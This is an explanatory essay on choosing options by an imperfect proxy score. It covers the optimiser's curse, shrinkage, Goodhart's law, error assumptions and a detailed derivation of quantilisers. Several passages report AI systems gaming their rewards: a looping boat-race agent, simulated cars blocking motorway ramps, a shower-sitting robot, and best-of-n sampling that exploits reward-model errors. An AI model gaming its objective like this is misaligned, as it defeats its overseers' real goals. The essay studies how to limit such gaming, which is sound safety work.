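# Selection rules that limit the harm from an unreliable proxy utility

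## Why picking the highest score goes wrong

Many decisions rely on a score that stands in for something nobody can measure before the decision is made. A firm ranks investments by forecast profit, and a charity ranks programmes by estimated lives saved per dollar. An option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the score overrates it, so picking the highest score favours overrated options. Decision theorists, statisticians and AI safety researchers have studied this problem, both to measure the harm and to find selection rules that limit it.

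A decision-maker has to choose from a set of *options*. The *proxy utility*, U, is a score that the decision-maker can compute for every option and select by. The *true utility*, V, is what the decision-maker wants, and nobody can compute it for every option before choosing. The difference between them is the *hidden cost*, c = U − V. An option with a score of 5 and a true value of 3 has a hidden cost of 2, and an option whose score is below its true value has a negative hidden cost. A *maximiser* takes the option with the highest U. It gets a true utility of U − c, so how well it does depends on how large c is for the highest-scoring options.

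### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) opens with an executive whose analysts recommend an innovative investment and forecast a large positive net present value (future profits, discounted to today's money). She can find no bias in the analysis, yet she feels sceptical. Smith and Winkler argue that she is right to be, even if the analysts have done nothing wrong.

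Suppose a hundred options each have a true value of exactly 0, and each option's score is its true value plus an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is unbiased, but the largest of the hundred errors averages about 2.5, so the highest-scoring option scores about 2.5 on average and is worth 0. The effect is smaller with fewer options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a passage from Russell and Norvig's textbook that gives the average overestimate as 0.85 standard deviations for three options and around 2 for thirty.

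A set of entirely worthless options is an extreme case. Suppose instead that the true values also vary, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores now have a variance of 2, half from the true values and half from noise. The winner scores about 3.5 and is worth about 1.8. Picking it was a good idea, because an option taken at random is worth 0 on average, but anyone who expected a value of 3.5 will get only about half of that.

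The result does not depend on normal distributions, or on independent errors. It needs only that each score be right on average, whatever the true values happen to be. Let w be the option with the highest score and g the option that is genuinely best. Then U(w) ≥ U(g), because w won, and V(w) ≤ V(g), because g is best. Subtracting the second from the first gives

c(w) = U(w) − V(w) ≥ U(g) − V(g) = c(g).

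The true values, not the errors, determine which option is g, so c(g) averages zero. The winner's hidden cost therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever the errors have some chance of putting the wrong option on top.

The expected disappointment depends on how close the options are. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart, with errors of standard deviation 1. Their first published figures were too low, so the figures here come from their *Correction* (2007). With no distance between the options, the expected disappointment is 0.85. At a distance of 1 it is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22), and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At a distance of 3 it is 0.07, and the choice is right 98% of the time. The expected disappointment is therefore largest when the options are nearly equal, which is also when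 a wrong choice loses the least value. This holds only while the errors are modest and similar across options.

### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler trace the problem to a misunderstanding of "unbiased." An unbiased score averages out to the true value over many repeated analyses of the same option. But the executive has only one set of scores and does not know the true values, so she needs the average true value *given these scores*.

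To compute it she needs a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values that she holds before seeing any scores, and a statement of how noisy the scores are. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on evidence, combines the two into a revised estimate for each option, and she ranks the options by those estimates. If the prior is normal with mean m and variance s², and the errors are normal with variance t², the revised estimate is

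m + [s² / (s² + t²)] × (U − m).

The bracket lies between 0 and 1, so every score moves towards m, and a noisy score moves further than a reliable one. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. In the second example above, m is 0 and both variances are 1, so the bracket is one half. The winner's score falls from 3.5 to 1.8, which matches its true value.

If the prior is right, a decision-maker who ranks options by their revised estimates gets, on average, the value she expects. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that this swaps one set of estimates for another, which should suffer from the same curse. The revised estimates avoid it because each is the average of V given all the scores, and those scores determine which option wins, so learning the winner adds no information.

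Shrinkage doesn't always improve her choice. If every score is equally noisy and the options share one prior, it moves the scores closer together without reordering them, so the same option wins with a more modest forecast. The choice can change when some scores are noisier than others. Another reader of the essay gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of the number inside. The first label is reliable and reads 50. Someone has added the difference between two throws of a twenty-sided die to each of the other nine, and the highest of those reads 60. The nine labels have a variance of about 72, and the dice alone would produce about 67, so nearly all of the spread is noise. Shrinking the nine labels towards their average by the same proportion brings the 60 down to a little over 49, just under the reliable 50. The nine boxes in fact held 45 coins each.

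The calculation with the boxes estimates the spread of true values from the scores themselves, which is the basic idea of a *hierarchical* model. Smith and Winkler use one, as does an article that Andrew Gelman published a year later and discusses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, apply the idea to A/B tests, the randomised comparisons companies use to choose between versions of a product. Other corrections include picking the winner on one part of the data and estimating its value on another. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several corrections and finds no single best one. That kind of data-splitting does best when the treatments are similar, while methods based on resampling the data often have low error when the differences are moderate.

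### When the error is not noise

All of these corrections treat the error as noise of a known kind. Even a very large error can be harmless if the decision-maker knows what kind to expect. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine true values with a variance of 1 and a proxy that is always off by exactly 10, upwards or downwards with equal probability. A score near 10 then almost certainly has an error of +10, and a score near −10 an error of −10, so Bayes' rule recovers nearly every true value. Among a hundred such options, a maximiser of the raw score would pick the best of the fifty or so that the proxy overrates, expecting it to be worth about 12 when it is worth about 2.2. A Bayesian would pick the best of all hundred, worth about 2.5, and would expect about that value.

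Now suppose the prior leaves out the large error, but the error still occurs. The decision-maker assumes the earlier set-up, with true values and errors both of variance 1, but a flaw in the scoring adds 10 points to one option whose true value is 0. That option's score of about 10 shrinks to about 5, while the highest score among the other options shrinks to about 1.8, so the decision-maker picks an option that is worth nothing. Averaging a hundred readings from the same instrument makes matters worse. It removes almost all the random noise but leaves the 10 points in place, so the bracket in the formula rises to 0.99, the revised estimate for that option rises to 9.9, and the decision-maker becomes very confident in a wrong estimate.

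A prior that gave even one chance in a thousand to a ten-point flaw would have caught this, because a score of 10 is about seven standard deviations from the mean if the scoring is sound, but ordinary if it has such a flaw. So the failure lies in the prior rather than in Bayes' rule. Demski and Garrabrant make the point in terms of *realisability*, the assumption that the prior gives some weight to the truth. They grant that a Bayesian who could trust her distribution to cover the risks would be safe in principle, but they doubt that anyone has such a distribution, especially after a search through many proposals has kept those that look best under that same prior. That survey still described shrinkage as a cure for the optimiser's curse itself, subject to those conditions. Demski retracted the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), writing that Bayes' rule does not fully defeat even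 this mildest version of the problem.

The *AISC team report*, written by participants in the research programme AI Safety Camp, gives practical reasons for the same pessimism. Priors are hard to specify, and the ideal one may take too much computation to use. The options that score best also usually lie far from the ones whose true value anyone has observed. A decision-maker can check the proxy against experience for mid-scoring options, but she must rely on the prior for the top-scoring ones, from which she will choose. This seems the most serious objection, because data about ordinary options are easy to get but carry little information about extraordinary ones, and a better statistical method does not remove that problem.

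These failures are instances of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The usual paraphrase is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of IBM, which once paid its programmers by the line of code. Lines written to earn more pay are a poor sign of useful work. Demski and Garrabrant list four mechanisms, one of which is the optimiser's curse. In the other three, selection pushes into a range where the score no longer tracks the goal, selection raises the score in a way that doesn't affect the goal (like carrying an umbrella to make it rain), or other agents manipulate the score on purpose. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that how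 bad the result can get depends on how often extreme errors occur. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, reported results in December from its tests for reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits a weakness in the scoring instead of completing its task. Even the models with the lowest rates had rates between 0.7% and 9.5%.

### A hundred plans

A decision-maker who lacks a trustworthy prior over true values may still have grounds for a weaker belief, that a certain *way of choosing* rarely picks a bad option, even if she has no idea which options the proxy overrates. For example, people might have chosen from much the same range of plans for years with tolerable results.

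A *lottery* is a probability distribution over options from which the decision-maker draws the one she will carry out. Choosing one option for certain is the lottery that gives it probability 1. The expected true utility of any lottery is its expected score minus its expected hidden cost. A *base distribution*, D, is a lottery whose average hidden cost the decision-maker believes to be small, and the *mean hidden cost*, k, is an upper limit on that average. D describes how to pick among options, unlike a prior, which describes what might be true of each one. A decision-maker can therefore have good reason to trust D without holding an opinion about the error of any single option. Quantilisers, which draw at random from the top-scoring fraction of D, use this kind of knowledge about D as a whole.

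In a small example, one hundred plans are equally likely under D and have scores of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00. The score equals the true utility for ninety-nine of them. The top-scoring plan has a hidden loss of 10, so its true utility is 1.00 − 10 = −9. The average hidden loss under D is 10/100, which gives k = 0.1.

The maximiser takes the top plan and gets −9. The most cautious alternative is *imitation*, which draws a plan from D without looking at the scores. The average score is 0.505 and the average hidden harm is 0.1, so imitation gets 0.405 in expectation. Plan ninety-nine would have been worth 0.99, but the decision-maker does not know that only the top plan has a hidden harm.

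Shrinkage does not help here. If she checks the proxy on any of the other ninety-nine plans, she finds no error, concludes that the noise has zero variance, and shrinks nothing. If she audits twenty plans at random, she misses the bad one four times in five. She should inspect the winner before acting on it when an inspection would reveal the loss, but this example is about the remaining cases, where the loss appears only once the plan is under way.

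A decision-maker also cannot work out from k which plans carry the hidden cost. If every plan had a hidden cost of 0.1, k would still be 0.1 and imitation would still get 0.405, but the maximiser would get 0.90 and would have been right to ignore the warnings. The scores, D and k are the same in both cases, so a decision-maker who knows only those cannot tell whether the top plan is worth 0.90 or −9.

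## Stating what is known about the error

Every guarantee about a selection rule depends on an assumption about the proxy's error, so the decision-maker has to work out what she knows about that error before she picks a rule. She might be able to bound it on every option, on average under D, or in one direction only. She might instead know the correlation between U and V, or how often extreme errors occur.

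### Why some statement is unavoidable

Suppose she states nothing about the error, and imagine an adversary who sees her rule and then sets the true utilities. If the rule picks one option for certain, the adversary can subtract any amount L from that option's utility and leave the rest alone. If the rule is a lottery, it gives at least one option, b, a probability S(b) below 1. The adversary can then leave b alone and subtract L from every other option, which lowers the lottery's expected utility by L × (1 − S(b)). Choosing b would have avoided this loss. The adversary need not exist, but it shows that her beliefs allow a loss of any size under every rule, including imitation, because nothing yet limits the hidden harm from D.

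If the proxy can err in any way at all, no selection rule can guarantee a shortfall smaller than half that of the worst possible choice. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a version of this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, where all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their theorem concerns agents that act over many steps, but the argument works for a single choice. Take any true utilities that fit the scores, and build a mirror world in which an option worth V is worth 1 − V instead. The scores could be the same in both worlds, so the rule picks the same lottery in both. Suppose that in the original world the best option is worth h, the worst is worth l, and the lottery is worth v on average. The lottery falls short of the best option by h − v in the original world and by (1 − l) − (1 − v) = v − l in the mirror world. These shortfalls add up to h − l, which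 is the shortfall of the worst possible choice in either world, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that gets maximum reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. Without further information, the robot has as much reason to suspect the reward for baking cakes as the reward it gets in the shower.

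*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that solving the problem by building a better proxy would take too much information. Under the paper's conditions, a very capable agent that pursues a fixed objective over outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies a prohibitive amount of information about her preferences. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. This safety is an assumption about what happens when nobody selects, and it resembles the belief that D has a small hidden cost.

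### A limit on every error

The simplest statement is that the proxy is never off by more than e:

|c(a)| ≤ e for every option a.

This is enough to make the maximiser safe. Let w again be the option with the highest score and g the one that is genuinely best. Then

V(w) ≥ U(w) − e ≥ U(g) − e ≥ V(g) − 2e.

The proxy overrates the maximiser's choice, w, by at most e and underrates the best option, g, by at most e, and it scores w at least as high as g. The maximiser therefore gets within 2e of the best option, however many options there are, and needs no base distribution. It can lose the full 2e if the proxy gives w and g equal scores, overrating w by e and underrating g by e.

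An error that is the same for every option does no harm because it doesn't change the ranking. If all the hidden costs lie in an interval of width W, the same steps show that the maximiser is within W of the best option. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses such an interval to bound how much the average error can change as an AI system moves away from its starting behaviour, but warns that the bound can be loose. For example, if U and V both lie between 0 and 1, W may be as large as 2, even though the average error can't exceed 1.

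A limit on every error is plausible for a physical instrument with a certified tolerance, such as a scale accurate to one gram, but much less so for a proxy for a complicated goal. Everitt and colleagues considered this assumption and rejected it because all their examples violate it. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game earns a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

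A weaker statement limits how many options the proxy gets wrong. Everitt and colleagues combine such a limit with an assumption that good states are plentiful. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that the limit is not enough by itself. It describes a railway junction with two trains and four possible settings of the switches. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9, turning only one is worth 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which, and turning both causes a crash worth 0. If a proxy gives the crash 1.0 and scores the other three settings correctly, maximising the proxy crashes the trains.

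The same thing can happen in any finite set where no option is perfect and not all are equally good. One wrong score is enough to rank the worst option first. Cross and colleagues also prove that for a continuous range of options, no test of how often the proxy is badly wrong can exclude every catastrophic proxy, because a proxy with a narrow enough spike at the worst point will pass. They note that their theorem shows only that such proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one.

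### A limit on the average error

The mean hidden cost takes account of both the size of each error and how often it comes up:

E_D[c] ≤ k,

where E_D is the average over options drawn from D. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, builds a general framework around this statement, which he calls the *robust reward problem*. It consists of a set of options, a proxy U, a base distribution D taken from human demonstrations, and a set of possible corrections I to the proxy. The true utility is U + I, so I is the hidden cost with its sign reversed. Carey calls the demonstrations *k-adequate* if I averages at least −k under D, which is the same as a mean hidden cost of at most k. The task is to choose the lottery S that maximises

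the minimum of E_S[U + I] over every correction I in the set that D demonstrates k-adequately.

The framework makes the decision-maker's assumptions explicit, because they consist of k, D and the set of corrections she considers possible.

Carey believes in k-adequacy because a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will still do it when demonstrating. A cook who never writes "wash your hands" in a recipe washes them anyway, so people who copy the cook will too. K-adequacy is plausible when D describes what competent people have done for years and somebody would have noticed any harm.

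A claim about the mean harm is much harder to support if the harm is rare or slow to appear. If one draw in a thousand causes 1,000 units of hidden harm, such draws alone add 1 unit to the mean, but a record of a hundred draws will contain none of them about 90% of the time.

### Which way the proxy errs

Errors can cancel in an average. Suppose D gives two options equal probability, and their hidden costs are 1,000 and −1,000. The mean hidden cost is 0. A rule that picks the overrated option 60% of the time has an expected hidden cost of 600 − 400 = 200, and larger errors could make this arbitrarily large. So k is usually more useful when combined with a limit on the individual errors, and Carey distinguishes three cases.

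*The proxy only overrates*, so c ≥ 0. Carey's example is a version of the computer game Video Pinball in which a player can gain points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The proxy is the game score, and the true utility is that score minus a penalty for the share of time the ball is trapped. The penalty is never negative, so the proxy is never lower than the true utility. The assumption would be poor for a hospital that ranked treatments by the money they save, because that score also leaves out benefits such as pain relief.

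One assumption is that *losses have a limit*, so the hidden cost c is at most some known B. If an investor's forecasts never exceed a profit of 100 and the investor can lose at most a stake of 10, the hidden cost is at most 110. The assumption fails when a plan can do far more damage than the amount anyone put into it.

A proxy's error may have no limit in either direction, as in Carey's version of Mountain Car. A car has to get out of a valley, and the true utility falls by 1 at every time step until it does. The proxy rewards the car at each step for being far to the right, so an agent trained on it waits on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. The proxy overrates waiting and can underrate finishing quickly.

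When the mean hidden cost is at most k, the best rule depends on what else is known about the error. If the proxy only overrates, a quantiliser gives the best guarantee. If losses have a limit, either maximising or imitation does. If neither condition holds, only imitation has any guarantee.

A proxy that sometimes underrates can be treated as one that only overrates, as long as it never underrates by more than a known amount b. Adding b to every score makes every hidden cost non-negative, but it also raises k by b, so the adjustment is useful only when b is small.

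### Correlation under the base distribution

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how people come up with proxies. A designer pictures ordinary behaviour and looks for a score that rises and falls with what she wants. They express this as a correlation between U and V under D:

r = E_D[(U − E_D[U]) × (V − E_D[V])] / (σ_U × σ_V), with r > 0,

where σ_U and σ_V are the standard deviations of U and V under D.

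One of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is a low total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under D, which here is normal driving. A system trained to raise average speed used its cars to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The correlation under D still held, because human drivers almost never stop permanently on a ramp and such behaviour barely affects the average. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation in all five environments they studied, and in all five, training on the proxy without restraint gave worse results than the ordinary behaviour. A correlation therefore doesn't justify maximising the proxy, although they prove a guarantee for rules that stay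 close to D.

A correlation can be used even when U and V are in different units, whereas c = U − V makes sense only if the units are the same. Assuming a correlation is least plausible when every option in D has already passed a screen on U. For example, if a university admits students by their exam marks, those marks may no longer predict which of the admitted students will do best. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the true utility and the error are independent and normally distributed, the correlation between U and V among the top-scoring options falls towards zero as the screen gets stricter, though very slowly.

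### Tails and independence

The last kind of statement describes how quickly large errors become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition, by which the error has a heavy tail under D if

e^(tx) × P_D(c > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. A normal error has a light tail and exceeds ten standard deviations less than once in 10²³ draws. An error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ is heavy-tailed and exceeds 10 once in a thousand draws.

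Light tails are plausible when an error is the sum of many small independent mistakes. Kwa and colleagues also found signs of light tails in reward models, the learned scoring functions that developers use to train language models. One model's scores for 16,000 machine-written texts looked roughly normal, although its scores for random strings were ambiguous. This evidence is indirect because they measured the scores, not the errors. Heavy tails are a better guess for anything that depends on financial returns.

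Independence, meaning that knowing the error would not help predict V, is a separate assumption that matters as much as the tails do. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with variance 1, and the proxy is exact unless V lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every value of V. But an option with a very high score is almost certainly a mediocre one with a large error, so V does not grow without limit as selection gets stronger. They give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because options near the top of the mediocre range need the smallest error to reach a given high score. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case with dependent heavy-tailed errors in which a lighter tail makes the true utility fall faster, the opposite of what happens under independence.

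The error's tails also affect how strictly one can select at a given correlation between the proxy and the true utility. For errors with thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a correlation of 0.9 may not justify selecting more strictly than the top 49%, and that even 0.99 justifies only the top 14%.

### The hundred plans again

The table applies the statements to the two cases that the decision-maker could not tell apart in the example of the hundred plans.

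| Statement | Top plan hides a loss of 10 | Every plan has a hidden cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on every error (e) | 10 | 0.1 |
| Width of the range of errors (W) | 10 | 0 |
| Mean hidden cost (k) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Proxy only overrates | yes | yes |
| Correlation (r) | 0.12 | 1 |
| Error independent of V | no | yes |

The table leaves out tails because a finite set of options cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues treat an error as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well, but one large error among ninety-nine zeros gives too little data to fit a curve.

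The decision-maker can rely only on what is true in both cases. An error limit of e = 10 is true in both, and guarantees that the maximiser will be within 20 of the best plan, or within 10 if she uses the width. The scores span less than 1, so this guarantee is useless, and in the bad case the maximiser does fall short by 9.99. A correlation of at least 0.12 is also true in both, but she would struggle to discover it, because any audit that misses the top plan will show a correlation of exactly 1. If the hidden loss were 17 instead of 10, the true correlation would be negative.

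That leaves the mean hidden cost, k, and the fact that the proxy errs only by overrating plans. A small audit is no better at finding k, since an audit that misses the top plan will give an estimate of 0. But k is an average over everything D produces, so she may be able to calculate it from totals. If a firm has carried out thousands of plans drawn from D, the losses will appear in its accounts even if nobody has traced them to particular plans.

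### Questions to ask about a proxy

- *What does the proxy get wrong?* *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes proxies that give the right goals the wrong weights, proxies that measure a goal in a different way, and proxies that cover only part of the domain. Wrong weights can support a limit on every error. If a goal is scored from 0 to 100 and its weight is off by at most 0.05, the error is at most 5. A substitute measure, like speed for commuting time, usually supports only a correlation.
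- *How wrong could it be about an option nobody has tried?* A limit on every error needs a reason that covers untried options too, such as a physical tolerance or a contract. Good agreement on a sample isn't enough.
- *Would a rare or delayed harm show up in the record of D?* If it would, and the record is long, the decision-maker can defend a value of k.
- *Does the proxy leave out benefits as well as costs?* If it leaves out only costs, it only overrates. If it also leaves out benefits, she needs to know how large they can be.
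- *Has anyone measured U and V for the same options, drawn from D?* Those pairs give an estimate of r. They also show whether a single error accounts for much of the total, which is a warning sign of a heavy tail.
- *Do bad options have more room for error than good ones?* A job applicant with a weak record has more reason to embellish it. If so, she should not assume that the error is independent of V.

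## Quantilisers, which sample from the top of a trusted distribution

If a decision-maker knows only that D has a mean hidden cost of at most k and that the proxy never underrates an option, she can still select by U to a limited degree, by drawing at random from the better-scoring part of D. Making that part smaller raises the expected score but risks more hidden cost. Jessica Taylor proposed this rule, the *quantiliser*, as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. GreaterWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Quantilization*, lists one of hers from September 2015, and MIRI's *New paper* introduces the workshop paper that followed in 2016. Carey notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch arrived at the same rule independently in 2017, for planning with a learned model of the world.

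Taylor's example is an AI system whose task is to make money on the stock market. A maximiser would take the most profitable strategy even if it crashed the market. Suppose D contains the strategies human traders use, weighted by how often they use them. Strategies that crash the market are then very rare in D, and a quantiliser that draws from the top tenth of D picks them at most ten times as often as the traders do.

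### The procedure

The decision-maker chooses a fraction q, above 0 and at most 1, and then takes four steps.

1. She ranks the options by U, highest first.
2. She goes down the ranking, adding up the options' probabilities under D, until the total reaches q. The score at which this happens is the threshold.
3. She gives every option above the threshold its probability under D divided by q. Options at the threshold share whatever probability remains, in proportion to D, and options below it get none.
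4. She draws one option from the resulting lottery.

Suppose four options score 9, 7, 4 and 1 and have probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60 under D. With q = 0.2, the options scoring 9 and 7 account for 0.15 of the 0.2, so the threshold falls at the option scoring 4. The quantiliser multiplies the top two probabilities by five, to 0.25 and 0.50, and the option scoring 4 gets the remaining 0.25. This raises the expected score from 2.75 under D to 6.75.

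*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shares the leftover probability among tied options in proportion to D, as in step 3, while Carey puts tied options in an arbitrary order. The guarantees below hold either way.

At q = 1 the rule is imitation. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches maximising U over only the options D can produce. She needs D, U and q to run the rule, and k matters only when she decides how small q should be.

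Often nobody can list all the options, but the decision-maker can still draw n options from D, keep the m with the highest scores, and pick one of those at random. Keeping the best 10 of 1,000 draws approximates a quantiliser with q = 0.01. This doesn't weaken the protection, because each draw has at most a 1/m chance of being picked and option a turns up n × D(a) times on average, so the probability of picking a is at most D(a) × n/m. The drawback is that a small q requires many draws, at least a million for a q of one in a million.

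With m = 1, the shortcut becomes best-of-n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes how best-of-n goes wrong for language models, where D is the model's own distribution of responses. If the learned score matches true quality only on typical responses, picking the highest-scoring of many responses favours those that exploit errors in the score.

MIRI presents quantilisation as a precise form of *satisficing*, which means accepting any option that meets a minimum score. A minimum gives little protection by itself, because the rule may take any option that meets it. With the hundred plans from earlier, a satisficer that accepts any score of 0.9 or more could still take the top plan and lose 9. MIRI also considers an AI system that satisfices by building a maximiser to do its work, since a maximiser would easily meet the minimum. A quantiliser would rarely build one if doing so is rare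 enough under D.

### Why the hidden cost is at most k/q

Let Q be the quantiliser's lottery. The density ratio of an option is Q(a)/D(a), and it never exceeds 1/q. It is exactly 1/q above the threshold and 0 below it. For the threshold itself, let A be the total probability under D of the options above it, and T the total probability under D of the options at it. The options above the threshold take up A/q of the lottery, which leaves (q − A)/q for the options at the threshold, so their density ratio is (q − A)/(qT). The running total reaches q at the threshold, so A + T ≥ q. Therefore q − A ≤ T, and the ratio is at most 1/q.

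If no hidden cost is negative, then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = E_D[c]/q ≤ k/q.

Subtracting this from the expected score gives the guarantee:

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q.

A quantiliser with q = 0.1 has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of D, and one with q = 0.01 has at most a hundred times. The proof requires c(a) to be non-negative at only one step, when multiplying both sides of Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q by c(a), because a negative c(a) would reverse the inequality.

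The bound of k/q on the expected hidden cost doesn't depend on U, so it would hold even if an enemy had designed the proxy to give the most harmful options the highest scores. A bad proxy can still make the selection useless.

The same argument limits the probability of a disaster. Let c be 1 for options that lead to the disaster and 0 for all others, so that the expected cost is the probability of disaster. If a draw from D has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of leading to the disaster, a draw from a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance. The decision-maker doesn't have to say how bad the disaster would be. These limits apply to a single draw, and the risk can grow when she applies the rule many times.

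### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that no rule can get a better guarantee from the same information. Take any lottery S over the options D can produce, and let R be its highest density ratio, which it has at option a*. An adversary who has to keep the mean hidden cost at k does the most harm by putting all of it on that option:

c(a*) = k/D(a*), and c(a) = 0 for every other option.

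The mean under D is D(a*) × k/D(a*) = k, so this cost fits everything the decision-maker knows. The expected hidden cost under S is S(a*) × k/D(a*) = Rk. No other hidden cost that fits what the decision-maker knows can have a higher expected value under S, because the proof of the k/q bound works for any lottery once R replaces 1/q. For a given k, the worst-case hidden cost of a lottery therefore depends only on its highest density ratio, R.

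In a lottery whose density ratio never exceeds R, each option a has probability at most R × D(a). The highest expected score comes from giving the top-scoring option its maximum probability, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1. Any lottery with a lower expected score gives probability to some option while a higher-scoring one is below its maximum, so moving probability to the higher-scoring option would improve it. Filling from the top produces the quantiliser with q = 1/R. So for every rule, some quantiliser has at least as high an expected score and no higher a worst-case cost, which makes the quantiliser with the best q a maximin rule.

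The difference can be large. Suppose that, with the hundred plans and k = 0.1, she tosses a coin, then imitates D on heads and takes the top-scoring plan on tails. This rule's expected score is about 0.753, close to the 0.755 of a quantiliser with q = 0.5. But it picks the top plan with probability 0.505, which is 50.5 times the plan's probability under D, so its worst-case hidden cost is 5.05, compared with 0.2 for the quantiliser.

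### Choosing a single option

A rule that always picks one option, a, gives it a density ratio of 1/D(a), so the rule's worst-case hidden cost is k/D(a). With a hundred options equally likely under D, the worst case is 100k, and with a million it is 1,000,000k. If the options form a continuum and D gives each one zero probability, the worst case has no limit.

Making the rule prefer options that are likely under D does not solve this. Suppose it picks the option with the highest

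U(a) + λ log D(a),

where λ sets the size of the bonus for being likely. All hundred plans are equally likely, so they all get the same bonus and the rule takes the top plan, whatever the value of λ. It gets −9, exactly as the maximiser does.

The bonus also depends on how finely the options are divided. If someone lists one plan as a thousand nearly identical versions, each version has a thousandth of the plan's probability, and the bonus falls by about 6.9λ although the plan has not changed. A quantiliser is almost unaffected, because the versions together have the same probability as before. Unlike this bonus, a penalty on how far the whole *lottery* departs from D favours spreading the probability out.

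Carey applies the point to machine learning. The published methods he knew of in 2019 for combining imitation with reward all used some weighted sum of the two. They were not designed to handle a wrong reward, and he points out that their losses can be arbitrarily large when the reward is wrong.

That worst-case claim needs a hidden cost that falls on one option but not on similar ones. In many problems, similar options have similar hidden costs. A very large cost on one option would then also fall on the options around it, and if D often produces those, the mean cost would exceed k. Under the extra assumption that similar options have similar costs, choosing a single option from a crowded part of D may be fairly safe. Knowing k does not justify that assumption, so the decision-maker would have to defend it separately.

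Options that D never produces are a more serious problem. Suppose an untried hundred-and-first plan has a score of 5 and a probability of zero under D. The plan could have a hidden loss, L, of any size without changing the mean hidden loss under D. Even a randomised rule that picks the plan just once in a thousand times would then have an expected hidden loss of at least L/1000, which has no upper limit because L has none. A quantiliser avoids the problem by never choosing anything outside D, so it can't take the new plan even if the score of 5 is accurate.

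### The hundred plans under a quantiliser

The table gives the average score and the average true utility for the two cases she cannot tell apart.

| q | Draws from | Average score | True utility if the top plan hides a loss of 10 | True utility if every plan has a hidden cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | all 100 plans | 0.505 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 | top 50 | 0.755 | 0.555 | 0.655 |
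| 0.2 | top 20 | 0.905 | 0.405 | 0.805 |
| 0.1 | top 10 | 0.955 | −0.045 | 0.855 |
| 0.01 (maximiser) | top plan | 1.000 | −9.000 | 0.900 |

With q = 0.5, for example, the average score is 0.755 and the expected hidden loss is 10/50 = 0.2, which leaves 0.555. With q = 0.1, the expected hidden loss is 10/10 = 1.0, which leaves 0.955 − 1.0 = −0.045. When the top plan hides the loss, every quantiliser achieves exactly its guaranteed minimum, E_Q[U] − k/q, because the only plan with a hidden loss is one it can draw.

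A moderate quantiliser beats imitation in both cases. The quantiliser's guarantee is no better than imitation's at q = 0.2, and much worse at q = 0.1. The protection can also lead to a worse result than maximising. If every plan has the same small hidden harm, the quantiliser with q = 0.5 gets 0.655, while the maximiser gets 0.90.

These are averages, and a single draw can turn out much worse. The quantiliser with q = 0.5 draws the top plan one time in fifty and then gets −9. The bound doesn't restrict how the cost is spread across plans. If each of the top ten plans had a hidden cost of 1, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 would still average −0.045 but never do worse than −0.09.

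Skipping the top ten plans and drawing from, say, plans 81 to 90 lowers the expected score without lowering the worst-case expected loss, because the density ratio is 10 either way. The reason for skipping them would be that the highest scores may be the least trustworthy, given the optimiser's curse. When the top plan hides the loss, as in this example, drawing from plans 81 to 90 gives 0.855. But she doesn't know where the loss is, and if it is on plan 85, the same draw gives 0.855 − 1.0 = −0.145. Cutting off the top can be the better rule if she has evidence that errors grow quickly with the score, which a value for k doesn't provide.

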